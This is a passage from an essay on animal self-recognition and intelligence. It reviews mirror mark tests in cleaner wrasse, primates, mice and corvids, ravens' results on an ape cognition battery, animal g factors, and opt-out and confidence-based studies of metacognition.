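Gallup told National Geographic that the wrasse might have mistaken its reflection for another fish and been alerting that fish to a parasite on its throat. But a wrasse that sees a parasite on another fish normally bites it, and these fish did not bite at the mark in the mirror. De Waal worried that the injection irritated the skin. Fish with a transparent mark did not scrape, so irritation alone was not the cause, but a slight itch together with the sight of a parasite might be. He was also unimpressed that the fish made only a single stereotyped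 movement, since chimpanzees do many things with a reflection. Some have used his sunglasses to look inside their mouths while feeling their teeth with a finger.

The 2022 study answered several of these objections. All 14 fish scraped a brown mark when they had a mirror, and none did without one. Six of those fish also received blue and green marks at other times and never scraped them. The injections were alike, so an itch combined with a visible mark is not enough to cause scraping. When the researchers injected the brown mark deeper in six more fish, the fish scraped equally often with and without a mirror, as one would expect if the mark hurt. Six fish that had already passed the mirror test did not scrape when they had brown marks and could see another marked fish through glass.

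A later review, *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025), reports that 37 of 38 fish with brown marks passed in total. It also reports that none of ten fish scraped a blue or green mark, five for each colour, although the original experiment used six fish that each received both. Either way, wrasse pass far more reliably than chimpanzees if the mark looks like something they would want to remove.

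### Photographs and first encounters

The fish might recognise themselves in a mirror only because the reflection moves when they do. Photographs don't move, so they remove this cue. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, showed photographs to ten wrasse before and after the fish had lived with a mirror and passed the mark test. The table gives the average number of aggressive acts in five minutes.

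| Photograph | Before the mirror | After passing the mark test |
|---|---|---|
| Own face and body | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Stranger's face and body | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| Own face on a stranger's body | Not tested | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face on own body | Not tested | 19.0 |

The fish had clearly learned a particular face, but they might have taken it for that of a harmless acquaintance. Wrasse tolerate neighbours that stay in their own territory but become more aggressive towards one that leaves and comes back, so the researchers imitated this with photographs. Eight fish attacked photographs of a returning neighbour 9.1 times on average and photographs of their own face 1.5 times. This doesn't quite rule out the acquaintance explanation, because the fish in the mirror had been a constant companion and may have seemed safer than any neighbour.

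The last experiment is harder to explain away. Eight fish with no mark on their bodies saw photographs of themselves with a brown spot painted on the throat, and six of them scraped their own throats. None did so after seeing an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. Because the fish had no injection to feel, the result also answers de Waal's objection about irritation. However, the effect was often slight, and three of the six scraped only once an hour.

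In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) then asked how quickly recognition develops. They marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. Six scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing one, the fastest after about half an hour. They typically attacked the reflection first, then kept away from it, then approached and watched it while moving. They began scraping only after this last stage had ended. Sogawa and colleagues argue that learning could not produce recognition so fast, and conclude that the fish were self-aware before they saw a mirror. Human adults who have never seen a mirror also recognise themselves within minutes.

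In the 2022 study, 5 of 9 fish without mirror experience had also scraped within two hours, but those researchers were more cautious and said that sceptics could use the result as evidence against self-recognition, because Gallup and Anderson expect animals new to mirrors to fail. The newer study shows in more detail what the fish did before scraping, but its conclusion is still too strong. A fish in a small tank with a mirror along one wall gets constant feedback from its reflection, and half an hour may be long enough to learn from it. The result also complicates the earlier evidence, because Sogawa and colleagues now think that the odd movements of the first week come after recognition, when the fish are exploring how mirrors work. Their group had previously interpreted these movements as fish testing whether the reflection was theirs.

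### Matching movements or knowing one's face

The psychologist Robert Mitchell has long argued that passing the mark test takes only two abilities. The animal has to understand that things in a mirror correspond to real things, and to match the movements it feels with the movements it sees. A chimpanzee that raises its arm and sees an arm rise can work out that the body in the mirror is its own, and therefore where the mark must be.

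A machine can do the matching, as the humanoid robot did when it picked out its own body on camera, and nobody would credit that robot with a concept of itself as an individual. On Mitchell's account, an animal that passes the mirror test has a bodily self-model and some self-location, since it represents which of the visible bodies is its own. This is a real achievement, similar to Perry's realisation that the torn sack of sugar was his own, but it doesn't require a self-concept.

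Gallup and the wrasse researchers think that animals that pass the mirror test have more than the ability to match movements. The photograph experiments support this view to the extent that matching movements can't explain how a fish recognises itself in a still picture. Kohda and his co-workers suggest that the two accounts may describe successive steps, in which a fish first matches movements and then stores an image of the face it has identified as its own.

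They call this stored image "private self-awareness", a term from Morin, who uses it for awareness of things that others can't observe, such as one's own emotions, perceptions and motives. He calls awareness of one's visible appearance "public". Other fish can see the face that the image represents, even if the image itself is inside the wrasse. So the photographs show that a wrasse can store information about its appearance and use it to find its own throat, but they don't show whether it is aware of its motives.

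Some animals can learn to pass the mirror test through training. Rhesus monkeys usually fail, but researchers in Shanghai trained some by shining an irritating laser on their faces in front of a mirror and rewarding them with food for touching the spot. After many sessions, the monkeys also touched marks they could not feel. De Waal compares this to teaching a monkey to type a line of Shakespeare, and notes that the trained monkeys also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the monkeys went on to use mirrors to inspect their genitals and groom under their chins, which nobody had trained them to do.

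*Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) describes monkeys in a Wisconsin laboratory that did something similar without training. They had surgical implants on their heads and used mirrors to groom around them. Two of these monkeys failed the standard mark test. But the five monkeys in the main experiments touched the implant area and their genitals nearly ten times as often with a small mirror as without one. Monkeys without implants did not use the mirrors this way. The implant may have given the monkeys a reason to look, or feeling and seeing it together may have taught them that the head in the mirror was their own.

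Mice may depend on touch in much the same way. In 2023 Jun Yokose, William Marks and Takashi Kitamura put ink on the foreheads of black mice. In front of a mirror, the mice groomed their heads more if the patch was white and large enough to feel, but not if it was small or black. To respond this way, they also needed experience with mirrors and with other black mice. A mouse can link what it feels on its head to the white patch it sees moving when it moves, so its grooming is weak evidence that it recognises itself by sight.

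### Why an animal might fail

Kohda's group deliberately produced a false negative by using blue and green marks. If they had used only those colours, they would have wrongly concluded that cleaner wrasse, which passed the test with brown marks, can't recognise themselves. Most experimenters have used marks that mean nothing to the animal.

Animals can also fail because they dislike eye contact or rely on other senses. Dogs ignore mirrors, but they sniff a sample of their own urine for longer when someone has added a strange smell to it. A small study can also miss the individuals that would pass. If 30% of a species would pass, a researcher who tests three animals has a 34% chance of seeing no passes. With 51 animals, as in the baboon study, that chance is about one in 80 million. But a large sample doesn't help if every individual fails for the same irrelevant reason, as the wrasse did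 with blue marks. The baboons' interest in spots on their hands and feet is therefore important evidence that they didn't fail simply because they were indifferent to marks.

Some failures of the mark test do look genuine. Researchers dabbed chocolate cream, a favourite food, on the heads of marmosets that could use a mirror to find hidden food. The marmosets tried to lick the chocolate off the mirror. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary accept that these monkeys probably did not recognise their own faces. This seems to conflict with their suggestion that any animal able to use a mirror as a tool has already recognised itself in it. Ravens and some other crows also fail the mark test, though they solve hard problems.

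### When did self-recognition evolve?

Views about how self-recognition evolved depend largely on how one interprets failures on the mirror test. Gallup thinks most animals that fail cannot recognise themselves. He argues that the ability evolved once, in an ancestor of humans and the other great apes, and that gorillas later lost it, perhaps because reduced competition for food and mates made it less valuable. He also thinks an animal that can recognise itself can use its own experience to understand other minds.

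De Waal rejects such a sharp boundary. He thinks self-awareness builds up in layers, like an onion, and that no animal lacks it completely, because even a monkey has to know whether a branch will bear its weight. Responses to mirrors also come in degrees. Capuchin monkeys fail the mark test, but from their first sight of a mirror they treated the reflection differently from a stranger, and females made about 38 times as much eye contact with the reflection as with a stranger. De Waal places great apes at the top and puts macaques, and perhaps cleaner wrasse, at an intermediate level. His view fits this variety well, but it ranks abilities that may not belong on one scale. Judging a branch requires a bodily self-model, and an animal could be excellent at judging branches without ever making sense of a reflection.

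Kohda and colleagues propose in their 2025 review that self-awareness is ancient. If a small-brained fish and some birds and mammals all have it, they may have inherited it from a fish that lived more than 400 million years ago, before the ancestors of land vertebrates split from those of most modern fish. Most vertebrates would then have it, and most failures on the mark test would be false negatives.

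Kohda and colleagues concede that the same evidence would fit self-recognition having evolved several times independently. Their main objection is that nobody has explained why it would have evolved in those particular species. This is a fairly weak argument, since wrasse have up to 3,000 encounters a day with the fish they clean, and this unusual life might explain it. The proposal of a common origin could also become impossible to refute if every failure counts as a false negative. To address this, Kohda and colleagues suggest retesting the species that failed, using marks that matter to those species. If most still failed, a common origin would look much less likely.

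### What a clear pass leaves unproved

Gallup once linked mirror self-recognition to abilities including a sense of one's own past and future, knowledge of other minds and an understanding of death. The mark test measures none of these. Children recognise themselves in mirrors years before they can reliably work out what someone else mistakenly believes. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary now think that self-awareness may be a prerequisite for such abilities, but that an animal can be self-aware without having any of them. In 2019, Kohda's group did not accept that passing the test showed self-awareness.

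Passing the mirror test also doesn't seem to go with other kinds of self-model. Vanhooland and colleagues gave their apes a box of food that an ape could not open while sitting on its lid. Every chimpanzee and gorilla opened it, and the gorillas did as well as the chimpanzees. An ape's success with the box did not correlate with its use of the mirror. Two chimpanzees accounted for 26 of the 27 times an ape used a mirror to inspect itself, so the comparison could easily have missed a real link. But the experiment does show that an ape can move its body out of the way without any sign of recognising its reflection.

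The wrasse experiments also limit how far intelligence could depend on knowing one's own face. Wild wrasse tell rivals apart, treat different client fish differently and find their way round a reef. Yet the wild-caught fish in these studies attacked photographs of themselves until they had lived with a mirror, so any self-model they used on the reef did not include their own appearance.

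## Are there intelligent animals that do not recognise themselves?

Gorillas that showed no sign of recognising their reflections could still get off the lid of a box to open it, but that is only one problem. A species that solved many kinds of problem without recognising itself would be much better evidence that intelligence doesn't require self-recognition. Ravens are the strongest candidate, because researchers have given them both a broad set of tests designed for apes and a careful mark test.

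### An ape test for ravens

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues published the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of short tasks for comparing chimpanzees, orangutans and young children. Children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world and better on social tasks. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which chose by pecking or pointing with their beaks. The birds took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old, except for one that stopped taking part in the second round.

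Nine of the tasks are about the physical world. In several, an experimenter hides food under one of three cups and then swaps the cups or rotates the tray. In another, the experimenter shakes an empty cup, and the raven has to infer from the silence that the food is in the other one. The raven also has to choose the larger of two amounts of food, work out which of two covered piles is larger after the experimenter adds to one, and choose an intact strip of cloth over a torn one to pull food within reach. The six social tasks include following a person's gaze, finding food by following a person's pointing finger, and working out which cup someone is trying to open.

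The ravens did best with quantities and worst at keeping track of hidden food. Their scores hardly changed between 4 and 16 months, so there is no sign that they learned the tests through practice. Pika and colleagues then compared them with the apes from the original study. For each type of task, the table below shows the success rate that their statistical model predicts for a typical ape on a task that a typical raven would get right 70% of the time.

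| Type of task | Raven | Chimpanzee | Orangutan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking hidden food | 70% | 91% | 85% |
| Communicating with a person | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| Causes and tools | 70% | 77% | 75% |
| Quantities | 70% | 76% | 72% |
| Reading a person's intentions | 70% | 75% | 72% |

The apes were clearly ahead only at tracking hidden food, which is odd because wild ravens hide food and come back for it. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food. They found no significant difference between ravens and apes on three further social tasks, for which they could not calculate how often a guess would succeed.

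The two people who gave the tests had also raised the birds and usually knew where the food was, so they may have given unintentional hints. But the ravens did worst at finding food under cups, where hints should have helped as much as in any other task. Pika and colleagues also caution that eight birds may not represent all ravens, and that ravens and apes may solve the same task in different ways.

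More seriously, the battery may not distinguish well between species. Long-tailed macaques and olive baboons score about as well as great apes on most of it. Four species of parrot, including African greys, performed at chance level on every group of tasks, although other experiments have found remarkable abilities in parrots. The parrots tested on the battery worked with people who had not raised them, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Low scores on the battery are therefore weak evidence of low intelligence.

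High scores are harder to explain away, since a raven can't do well on so many different tasks with a single strategy. But nearly all the tasks involve finding food or dealing with a human, so the ravens' results are good evidence of breadth only within that range of problems. The battery also doesn't grade its problems by difficulty, so it can't measure generality in Hernández-Orallo's exact sense.

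### Ten ravens and a red mark

Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species*, gave a mark test to ten ravens and six azure-winged magpies, which are both corvids, or members of the crow family. Most of these ravens had not taken the ape battery, though one may have, because both raven studies list a female called Aramis who hatched in 2014.

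Vanhooland and colleagues trained their ravens to let a person touch them with a brush. This avoided the usual method of catching and holding a bird to mark it, which is stressful. After the ravens had spent at least four hours with a mirror, the researchers painted red food colouring on each bird's head or throat. In other sessions they used a clear liquid as a sham mark, or replaced the mirror with a wooden board. Each bird had two 20-minute sessions in each condition.

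None of the ravens or magpies tried to reach a mark that it could see only in the mirror. Seven carrion crows had earlier failed a similar test. The ravens and magpies were not indifferent to marks, because they usually responded within a minute when the researchers put coloured marks where they could see them directly.

The ravens did spend longer in front of the mirror when they had a red mark than when they had a clear one. Vanhooland and colleagues point out that the ravens may have been surprised by a change in their own appearance or in what they took to be another raven. The ravens also preened and scratched themselves more in front of the mirror than in front of the other surfaces. In chimpanzees, such behaviour can be an early sign of self-recognition, but birds also preen when they are stressed.

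All ten ravens failed the test, which makes widespread self-recognition in ravens unlikely. If a third of ravens could pass, the chance that all ten would fail is less than 2%. But if only one in ten could pass, that chance is 35%, so the study can't rule out self-recognition in a minority of ravens.

The results for other corvids are similar. In the 13 mark tests that Vanhooland and colleagues list, only 7 of 98 birds passed. Two Eurasian magpies passed in one study and four Indian house crows in another. No birds passed when other researchers retested both species, including the five house crows that Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar (2021) tested in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*. The total depends on what counts as a pass. Vanhooland and colleagues count one of ten Clark's nutcrackers as passing, while Baciadonna, Cornero and colleagues (2021), in *Mirror-mediated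 string-pulling task in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, report that six of the ten showed evidence of self-recognition.

Some corvids may fail the mark test because they hardly look in the mirror. In *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* (Baciadonna, Cornero and colleagues, 2023), seven jays could eat the same food in front of either a mirror or a wooden panel. Over 16 sessions they took 21 pieces from the mirror side and 89 from the wooden side. When the researchers put waxworms, a food the jays preferred, in front of the mirror, four jays took nearly all of them but showed almost no interest in their reflections. The researchers decided not to run a mark test. However, fear of mirrors can't explain the ravens' failure, because the ravens preferred the mirror to the board.

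### Finding food with a mirror

A bird might also fail the mark test because it can't make sense of mirrors at all, though some birds apparently can. Baciadonna and colleagues describe an experiment by Felipe Medina and colleagues in which four New Caledonian crows had to find food hidden in one of four boxes, using a mirror to see which box held it. All four learned to do this within about 30 trials. Irene Pepperberg and colleagues had earlier found that two African grey parrots, Alo and Kyaaro, could use a mirror to find food, even when the experimenters changed the layout and added new hiding places.

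These crows and parrots are weaker evidence than the ravens that an animal can be intelligent without recognising itself. Researchers often cite them as using mirrors without recognising themselves, and the crows did react to their reflections as if to other crows. Neither species clearly used the mirror to inspect itself, but one parrot may have used it to look at the bottom of its foot, and the experimenters didn't give either species a mark test.

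To find food this way, a bird has to learn how places in the mirror correspond to real places, but it doesn't have to identify its own reflection. Using a mirror to guide its own reach is harder, because the animal has to connect the movements it makes with the movements it sees. Baciadonna and colleagues adapted this task for Eurasian jays, which have no hands, by having them pull one of two strings to get a waxworm. Four jays learned to pull the correct string when they could see the worm directly, but none succeeded when they could see it only in a mirror, even though three had 200 attempts. They may not have understood the reflection, or the apparatus may have given them too little visual feedback as they pulled.

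Birds with eyes on the sides of their heads also have a wide field of view, which casts some doubt on the successes. Parishar and colleagues cite a later study of pigeons, which suggests that birds in such experiments find objects by using peripheral vision rather than reflections. If the crows and parrots could see the food directly, their success does not show how well they understand mirrors.

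### The g factor in mice, pigeons and dogs

Researchers have also looked for general intelligence in animals by calculating g factors. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports a g factor in pigeons and reviews experiments in which Louis Matzel and colleagues found one in mice. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues, 2024) reports one in pet dogs.

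| Animals | Tasks that contributed to the factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, in several experiments | Five kinds of learning | 38–43% |
| 22 pigeons | Pairing pictures, remembering a colour for a few seconds, adjusting when the rewarded colour changes | 44–45% |
| 129 dogs | Getting food from a box, persisting with a toy, remembering a hiding place, two kinds of learning from rewards | 30% |

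These percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers used different statistical methods. The figure for pigeons is also less impressive than it looks because it comes from four measures. Even if these were unrelated, a single component would explain at least 25% of the variance, and chance correlations in a sample of about 20 birds would raise that minimum.

The result also depended on which tasks Flaim and Blaisdell included. When they added a reaction-time test, they found two factors of similar size, explaining 36% and 32% of the variance, instead of a single general factor. They argue that the reaction-time test may have measured movement more than thought, which is plausible, particularly since the pigeons ranged from 1 to 18 years old. They also acknowledge that all the tasks used the same touchscreen and rewarded the birds with food, so a hungry pigeon comfortable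 with the screen might have done well on everything.

The dog study is stronger. Bognár and colleagues began with seven tasks and discarded two with unreliable results. The best statistical model had separate factors for problem-solving and learning, with a general factor above them. Dogs with higher general scores also learned a new task in fewer trials. They also tended to explore more and to prefer new toys. Bognár and colleagues treat this as support for their interpretation, because exploration goes with good performance in many species. But bold dogs could also do well on many tasks because they are more willing to try things.

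Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, think the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but they warn that researchers still need to establish that an animal g factor measures it, especially in primates. They add that some skills develop automatically, while others begin as flexible learning and become automatic with practice. An adult animal could therefore have many specialised skills, only some of which it acquired through general intelligence.

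None of these test batteries measured a self-model. Dogs ignore mirrors, and pigeons don't pass the mark test unless experimenters train them to. So if the g factors in these species are real, animals don't need to recognise themselves for a g factor to appear. But a g factor doesn't measure the breadth of an animal's intelligence, so this is little evidence about whether breadth requires self-recognition.

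Testing the same animals for both intelligence and self-recognition would be more informative. Vanhooland and colleagues cite a study by Carla Krachun and colleagues in which chimpanzees that showed signs of recognising themselves in mirrors also did better overall on social tasks. Self-recognition might help chimpanzees understand others, as Gallup has long argued. Or some chimpanzees might do better on both kinds of test because they are more attentive or more at ease with experimenters.

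### A fish with the opposite profile

Cleaner wrasse pass the mark test much more reliably than chimpanzees when the mark looks like a parasite, but researchers haven't shown that wrasse can solve anything like the range of problems in the ape battery. If ravens can solve a wide range of problems without recognising themselves, and wrasse recognise themselves but can't solve nearly as many kinds, then either ability can exist without the other.

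The case for wrasse being narrow is weaker than the case for ravens being broad, because it relies mostly on missing evidence. Fish can do more than people once assumed. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, describe cichlids that can infer that A ranks above C after learning that A ranks above B and B above C. They also describe sticklebacks that adjust when and from whom they learn about food, and reef fish that hunt together with other species. But these skills were found in different kinds of fish, so they don't show that any one species has general intelligence. Even if wrasse are narrow, only animals like the ravens can show whether general intelligence requires self-recognition.

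Bräuer and colleagues argue that skills such as using tools, cooperating and taking another's perspective evolve separately, in response to the problems each species faces, so we shouldn't expect a species that has one to have the others. For example, most apes don't reliably follow a pointing finger to hidden food, while dogs and other domesticated animals often do. On this view, recognising oneself in a mirror is another separate skill, and ravens may lack it because it was never useful to their ancestors.

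Their argument works better for some self-models than for others. Few wild animals benefit from knowing what their own faces look like, but every animal that moves can benefit from predicting what its body will do. If bodily self-models help with many more problems than mirror self-recognition does, a species could easily be broadly intelligent without recognising itself in a mirror, yet still depend on a model of its body.

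### What ravens may know about themselves

A raven could have a good bodily self-model and still fail the mark test because it doesn't connect the movements it feels with the movements it sees in a mirror. Ravens are acrobatic fliers, so they probably sense their wingspan at least as well as bumblebees do, though the test battery didn't measure this.

One of the social tasks in the ape battery may involve a form of self-location. An experimenter stands with her back to some food that the raven can't reach. To get the food, the raven has to walk into her view, then go back and draw her attention to the food. A raven that does this may be representing whether the person can see *it*, which is what the dot labelled "me" on Schellenberg's map is for. But it might instead have learned that people hand over food only after it has walked in front of their faces.

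If the mark test depends on matching movements, as Robert Mitchell argues, a raven that fails it may still have a self-concept. A self-concept would be useful in a raven group. Jorg Massen and colleagues found that ravens notice when other ravens reverse their ranks, and a raven that could also represent its own rank would know which birds it could safely challenge. It might represent its rank with a full self-concept or with a record of which birds usually beat it in fights.

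The evidence for an autobiographical self is no clearer, because ravens might choose useful tools without imagining their own future. Some crows do seem to monitor their own memories. This would be a form of metacognition, and an animal could do it without knowing what it looks like.

The ravens are therefore good evidence that an animal can solve a wide range of problems without recognising its reflection, but not that it can do so without a self-model. Macaques and baboons support the same conclusion, since they do about as well as apes on most of the battery and usually fail the mark test. A more demanding experiment would give the same birds the ape battery, a mark test and a test of whether they take their own size into account, such as flying through gaps of different widths. If birds that misjudged their own size still did well across the battery, that would be evidence, of a kind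 no mirror test can provide, that general intelligence doesn't require this part of a bodily self-model.

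## Does solving problems require knowing what one knows?

Metacognition could help with far more problems than recognising one's reflection could. A student who can tell which chapters she has forgotten can reread them, and in the exam she can leave the questions she is unsure of until last. Animals can't say that they have forgotten something, as people can, so researchers give them a way to act on their uncertainty.

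### Declining a test

In an opt-out experiment, an animal gets a good reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. On some trials it can decline the test and take a smaller but certain reward, while on others it has to answer. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals* (2009), describe two signs of metacognition that researchers look for. The animal should decline hard tests more often than easy ones. It should also do better on tests it chooses to take than on forced tests, especially when the tests are hard.

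Suppose a monkey must pick which of four pictures it saw earlier. It remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses, so it gets 62.5% of tests right when it can't decline any. If it could decline tests but did so at random, it would still get 62.5% of the tests it took right. If it declined whenever it had forgotten the picture, it would get all the tests it took right.

In 2001 Robert Hampton gave rhesus monkeys a test of this kind. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, chose whether to take or decline the test before the four pictures appeared. A correct answer earned a peanut, and declining earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less. On a third of the trials, the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. Hampton also varied the delay between about 12 seconds and three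 minutes, and the monkeys declined more often after long delays. In some trials he showed no picture at the start, so there was nothing to remember. Hampton explains in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) that the monkeys declined most of those tests.

In a 2007 study by Foote and Crystal, three rats heard a noise lasting between two and eight seconds and had to press one lever if it was short and another if it was long. On some trials they could decline to answer. A correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining earned three. The rats declined most often when the length was close to the middle of the range, and on those difficult trials they were less accurate when they had to answer than when they chose to. They had little to gain by declining, though, because a rat that guesses is right half the time and so also earns three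 pellets on average.

Even honeybees avoid some difficult choices. In *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices* (2013), Perry and Barron trained bees to find sugar solution either above or below a visual reference, with a bitter solution in the wrong place. A bee could also leave the chamber without choosing, giving up the chance of sugar but avoiding the bitter solution. The bees left more often when the positions were harder to tell apart. They might have learned which arrangements tended to end badly, but *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (Perry and Barron, 2012) reports that some bees also used the exit in a newly learned task. Only some of the bees behaved in these ways.

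### Knowing that one has forgotten, or just forgetting

In 2008 David Smith and colleagues showed that an animal could produce both signs of metacognition without monitoring anything. In their model, an animal has several possible responses and makes whichever is strongest. Past rewards give the response of declining a low, constant strength. The strength of the other responses depends on how clear the stimulus or memory is.

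Suppose a monkey's tendency to take the test starts at 1 and halves every 50 seconds, while its tendency to decline stays at 0.3. The monkey takes the test after 50 seconds, when the first tendency is 0.5, but declines after 100 seconds, when it is 0.25. If memories fade faster on some trials than on others, the monkey will decline the tests it was most likely to get wrong, and will therefore do better on those it takes.

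Crystal and Foote accept that this model explains their own results with rats and think it may also explain Hampton's. When Hampton showed no picture, the last one the monkey had seen came from the previous trial, so its memory of that picture had had a long time to fade. Removing the reward for declining a trial doesn't solve the problem either. In one experiment, monkeys got no food for declining, but a wrong answer led to a 20-second wait. Crystal and Foote simulated this arrangement and found that an animal with a moderate tendency to decline would get the most food per minute.

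Hampton considers three other explanations for why an animal declines a trial. It may be responding to visible or audible signs that the trial is hard, or to its own hesitation. It may also decline because it has no strong urge to do anything else, which is possible only if the options to decline and to answer are available at the same time. The table gives his verdicts on five experiments.

| Experiment | Signs of difficulty | Own hesitation | No stronger urge |
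|---|---|---|---|
| A dolphin declined to classify similar tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Rats declined to classify noises | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys bet tokens on answers they had just given | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Apes and monkeys looked into tubes before choosing one | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Hampton's monkeys declined memory tests | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

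Hampton's experiment with pictures therefore withstands criticism best, though Crystal and Foote's objection about fading memories still applies. The timing partly answers it, because the monkeys chose whether to take or decline the test before the pictures appeared. The strength of a monkey's memory affected that choice, and it couldn't have done so by changing the urge to touch a particular picture. The monkeys must have learned to use some feature of their own memory as a cue, much as they could have learned to use a light. That is enough to count as metacognition, although Crystal and Foote also require a second representation that is about the memory itself.

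Later experiments strengthen the case that monkeys know what they know. *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys* (Hampton, Engelberg and Brady, 2020) reports that researchers used a computerised version of the tube task to test many alternative explanations, and rejected them. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018) describes monkeys that had to remember which of two pictures had come first. They declined to answer more often when the pictures had appeared close together in the list, which made the order harder to remember. But they could judge the difficulty only after seeing the two pictures, so they might have declined because they felt only a weak urge to choose either one.

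The results also show that metacognition and mirror self-recognition don't always occur together. Rhesus monkeys usually fail the mark test. Gorillas usually fail it too, but *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024) reports no significant differences between great ape species in tests of whether they seek information when they need it.

Capuchin monkeys may solve problems well with little metacognition. Wild capuchins crack nuts with stones, but Hampton and colleagues report that capuchins are much less likely than rhesus monkeys to show memory monitoring, even in identical tests. The evidence for metacognition is also weak in pigeons and dogs. Hampton and colleagues warn that these differences may come partly from researchers' methods or from how much effort they have put into studying each species.

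### How to measure what people know about their own knowledge

People can rate their confidence after each answer, but these ratings are hard to interpret on their own, because someone who is good at a task also finds it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers therefore measure performance and confidence on the same scale.

The measure of performance is d′, pronounced "d-prime". In a task where the correct answer is either "left" or "right",

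d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is how often a person answers "left" when that is correct, and F is how often they answer "left" when it is wrong. The function z converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone with an H of 84% and an F of 16% has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

Meta-d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the d′ that would produce the same pattern of confidence in an ideal observer, whose confidence reflects all the evidence behind each answer. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives *metacognitive efficiency*. The table gives examples of three invented people who call each answer "confident" or "unsure".

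| | Ida | Joe | Kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 84% | 84% | 69% |
| Confident when right | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Confident when wrong | 14% | 36% | 36% |
| d′ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta-d′ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ida and Joe are equally good at the task, but Joe is confident in more than twice as many of his mistakes as Ida is in hers. His confidence is only as informative as Kit's, although he has better evidence. Efficiency can also exceed 1, for example when people answer in a hurry and then notice their mistakes.

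Efficiency is different from overall confidence. A man who is certain of every answer has high overall confidence, but no one can tell from it which of his answers are right.

Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, asked whether people who are efficient on one task are efficient on others. They gave 181 young adults four tasks with 40 questions each. The participants remembered pairs of words, answered general knowledge questions, judged which of two circles contained more dots, and added up the numbers in a string such as 7A5N2 while remembering its letters.

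| Pair of tasks | Correlation in performance | Correlation in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Word pairs and knowledge | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Word pairs and letter strings | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Dots and knowledge | −0.08 | 0.69 |
| Dots and letter strings | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Knowledge and letter strings | 0.25 | 0.41 |

All the correlations in efficiency except the first were clearly above zero. The most striking pair is dots and knowledge, where performance on one task did not predict performance on the other, but efficiency was strongly correlated. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that people may have a general ability to judge how difficult a question is.

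These correlations depend on a statistical method that estimates everyone's efficiency together. When Mazancieux and colleagues estimated each person's efficiency separately, only two of the six correlations were significant and none exceeded 0.25. Forty questions are too few for a precise individual estimate, and imprecise estimates weaken correlations, so the joint estimates are probably more accurate. Even so, the strongest correlation leaves about half the variation in efficiency unexplained.

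Brain imaging also suggests that metacognition is partly general. In *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) scanned 24 people while they rated their confidence in judgments of brightness and memory. Some patterns of brain activity predicted confidence in both tasks, while others predicted it in only one.

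### Does metacognition go with a high IQ?

Laboratory measures of metacognitive efficiency show little correlation with IQ. *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* (Palmer, David and Fleming, 2014) reports correlations of 0.12 for a visual task and 0.11 for a memory task. Neither was significant, but the samples contained only 33 and 27 people. The true correlation for the visual task could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.44. Palmer and colleagues cite earlier studies of younger adults that also found no correlation.

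Somatori and Kunisato (2022), in *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, used a different measure. They estimated each person's chance of answering each question correctly and calculated how closely the person's confidence followed it. Among 78 students tested on general knowledge and memory for pictures, this measure did not correlate with ability at the tasks. Students' scores on it in one task did correlate with their scores in the other, though a second experiment gave weaker results.

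Studies of learning, however, have linked metacognition to academic performance. In 2018 Kazuhiro Ohtani and Tetsuya Hisasaka combined the results of 118 articles and found a correlation of 0.28 between the two. Metacognition still predicted performance after they took intelligence into account.

Marcel Veenman and colleagues gave larger figures in 2006, drawing mostly on studies that observed students at work. On average, metacognitive skill alone accounted for 17% of the variance in learning, intelligence alone for 10%, and the two shared another 20%. These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 between metacognitive skill and intelligence.

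The results differ largely because the studies measure different things under the same name. A questionnaire might ask students whether they check their work, but some misremember what they do, and those who rarely notice their mistakes may believe they check carefully. Questionnaires therefore tend to predict performance less well than observation does.

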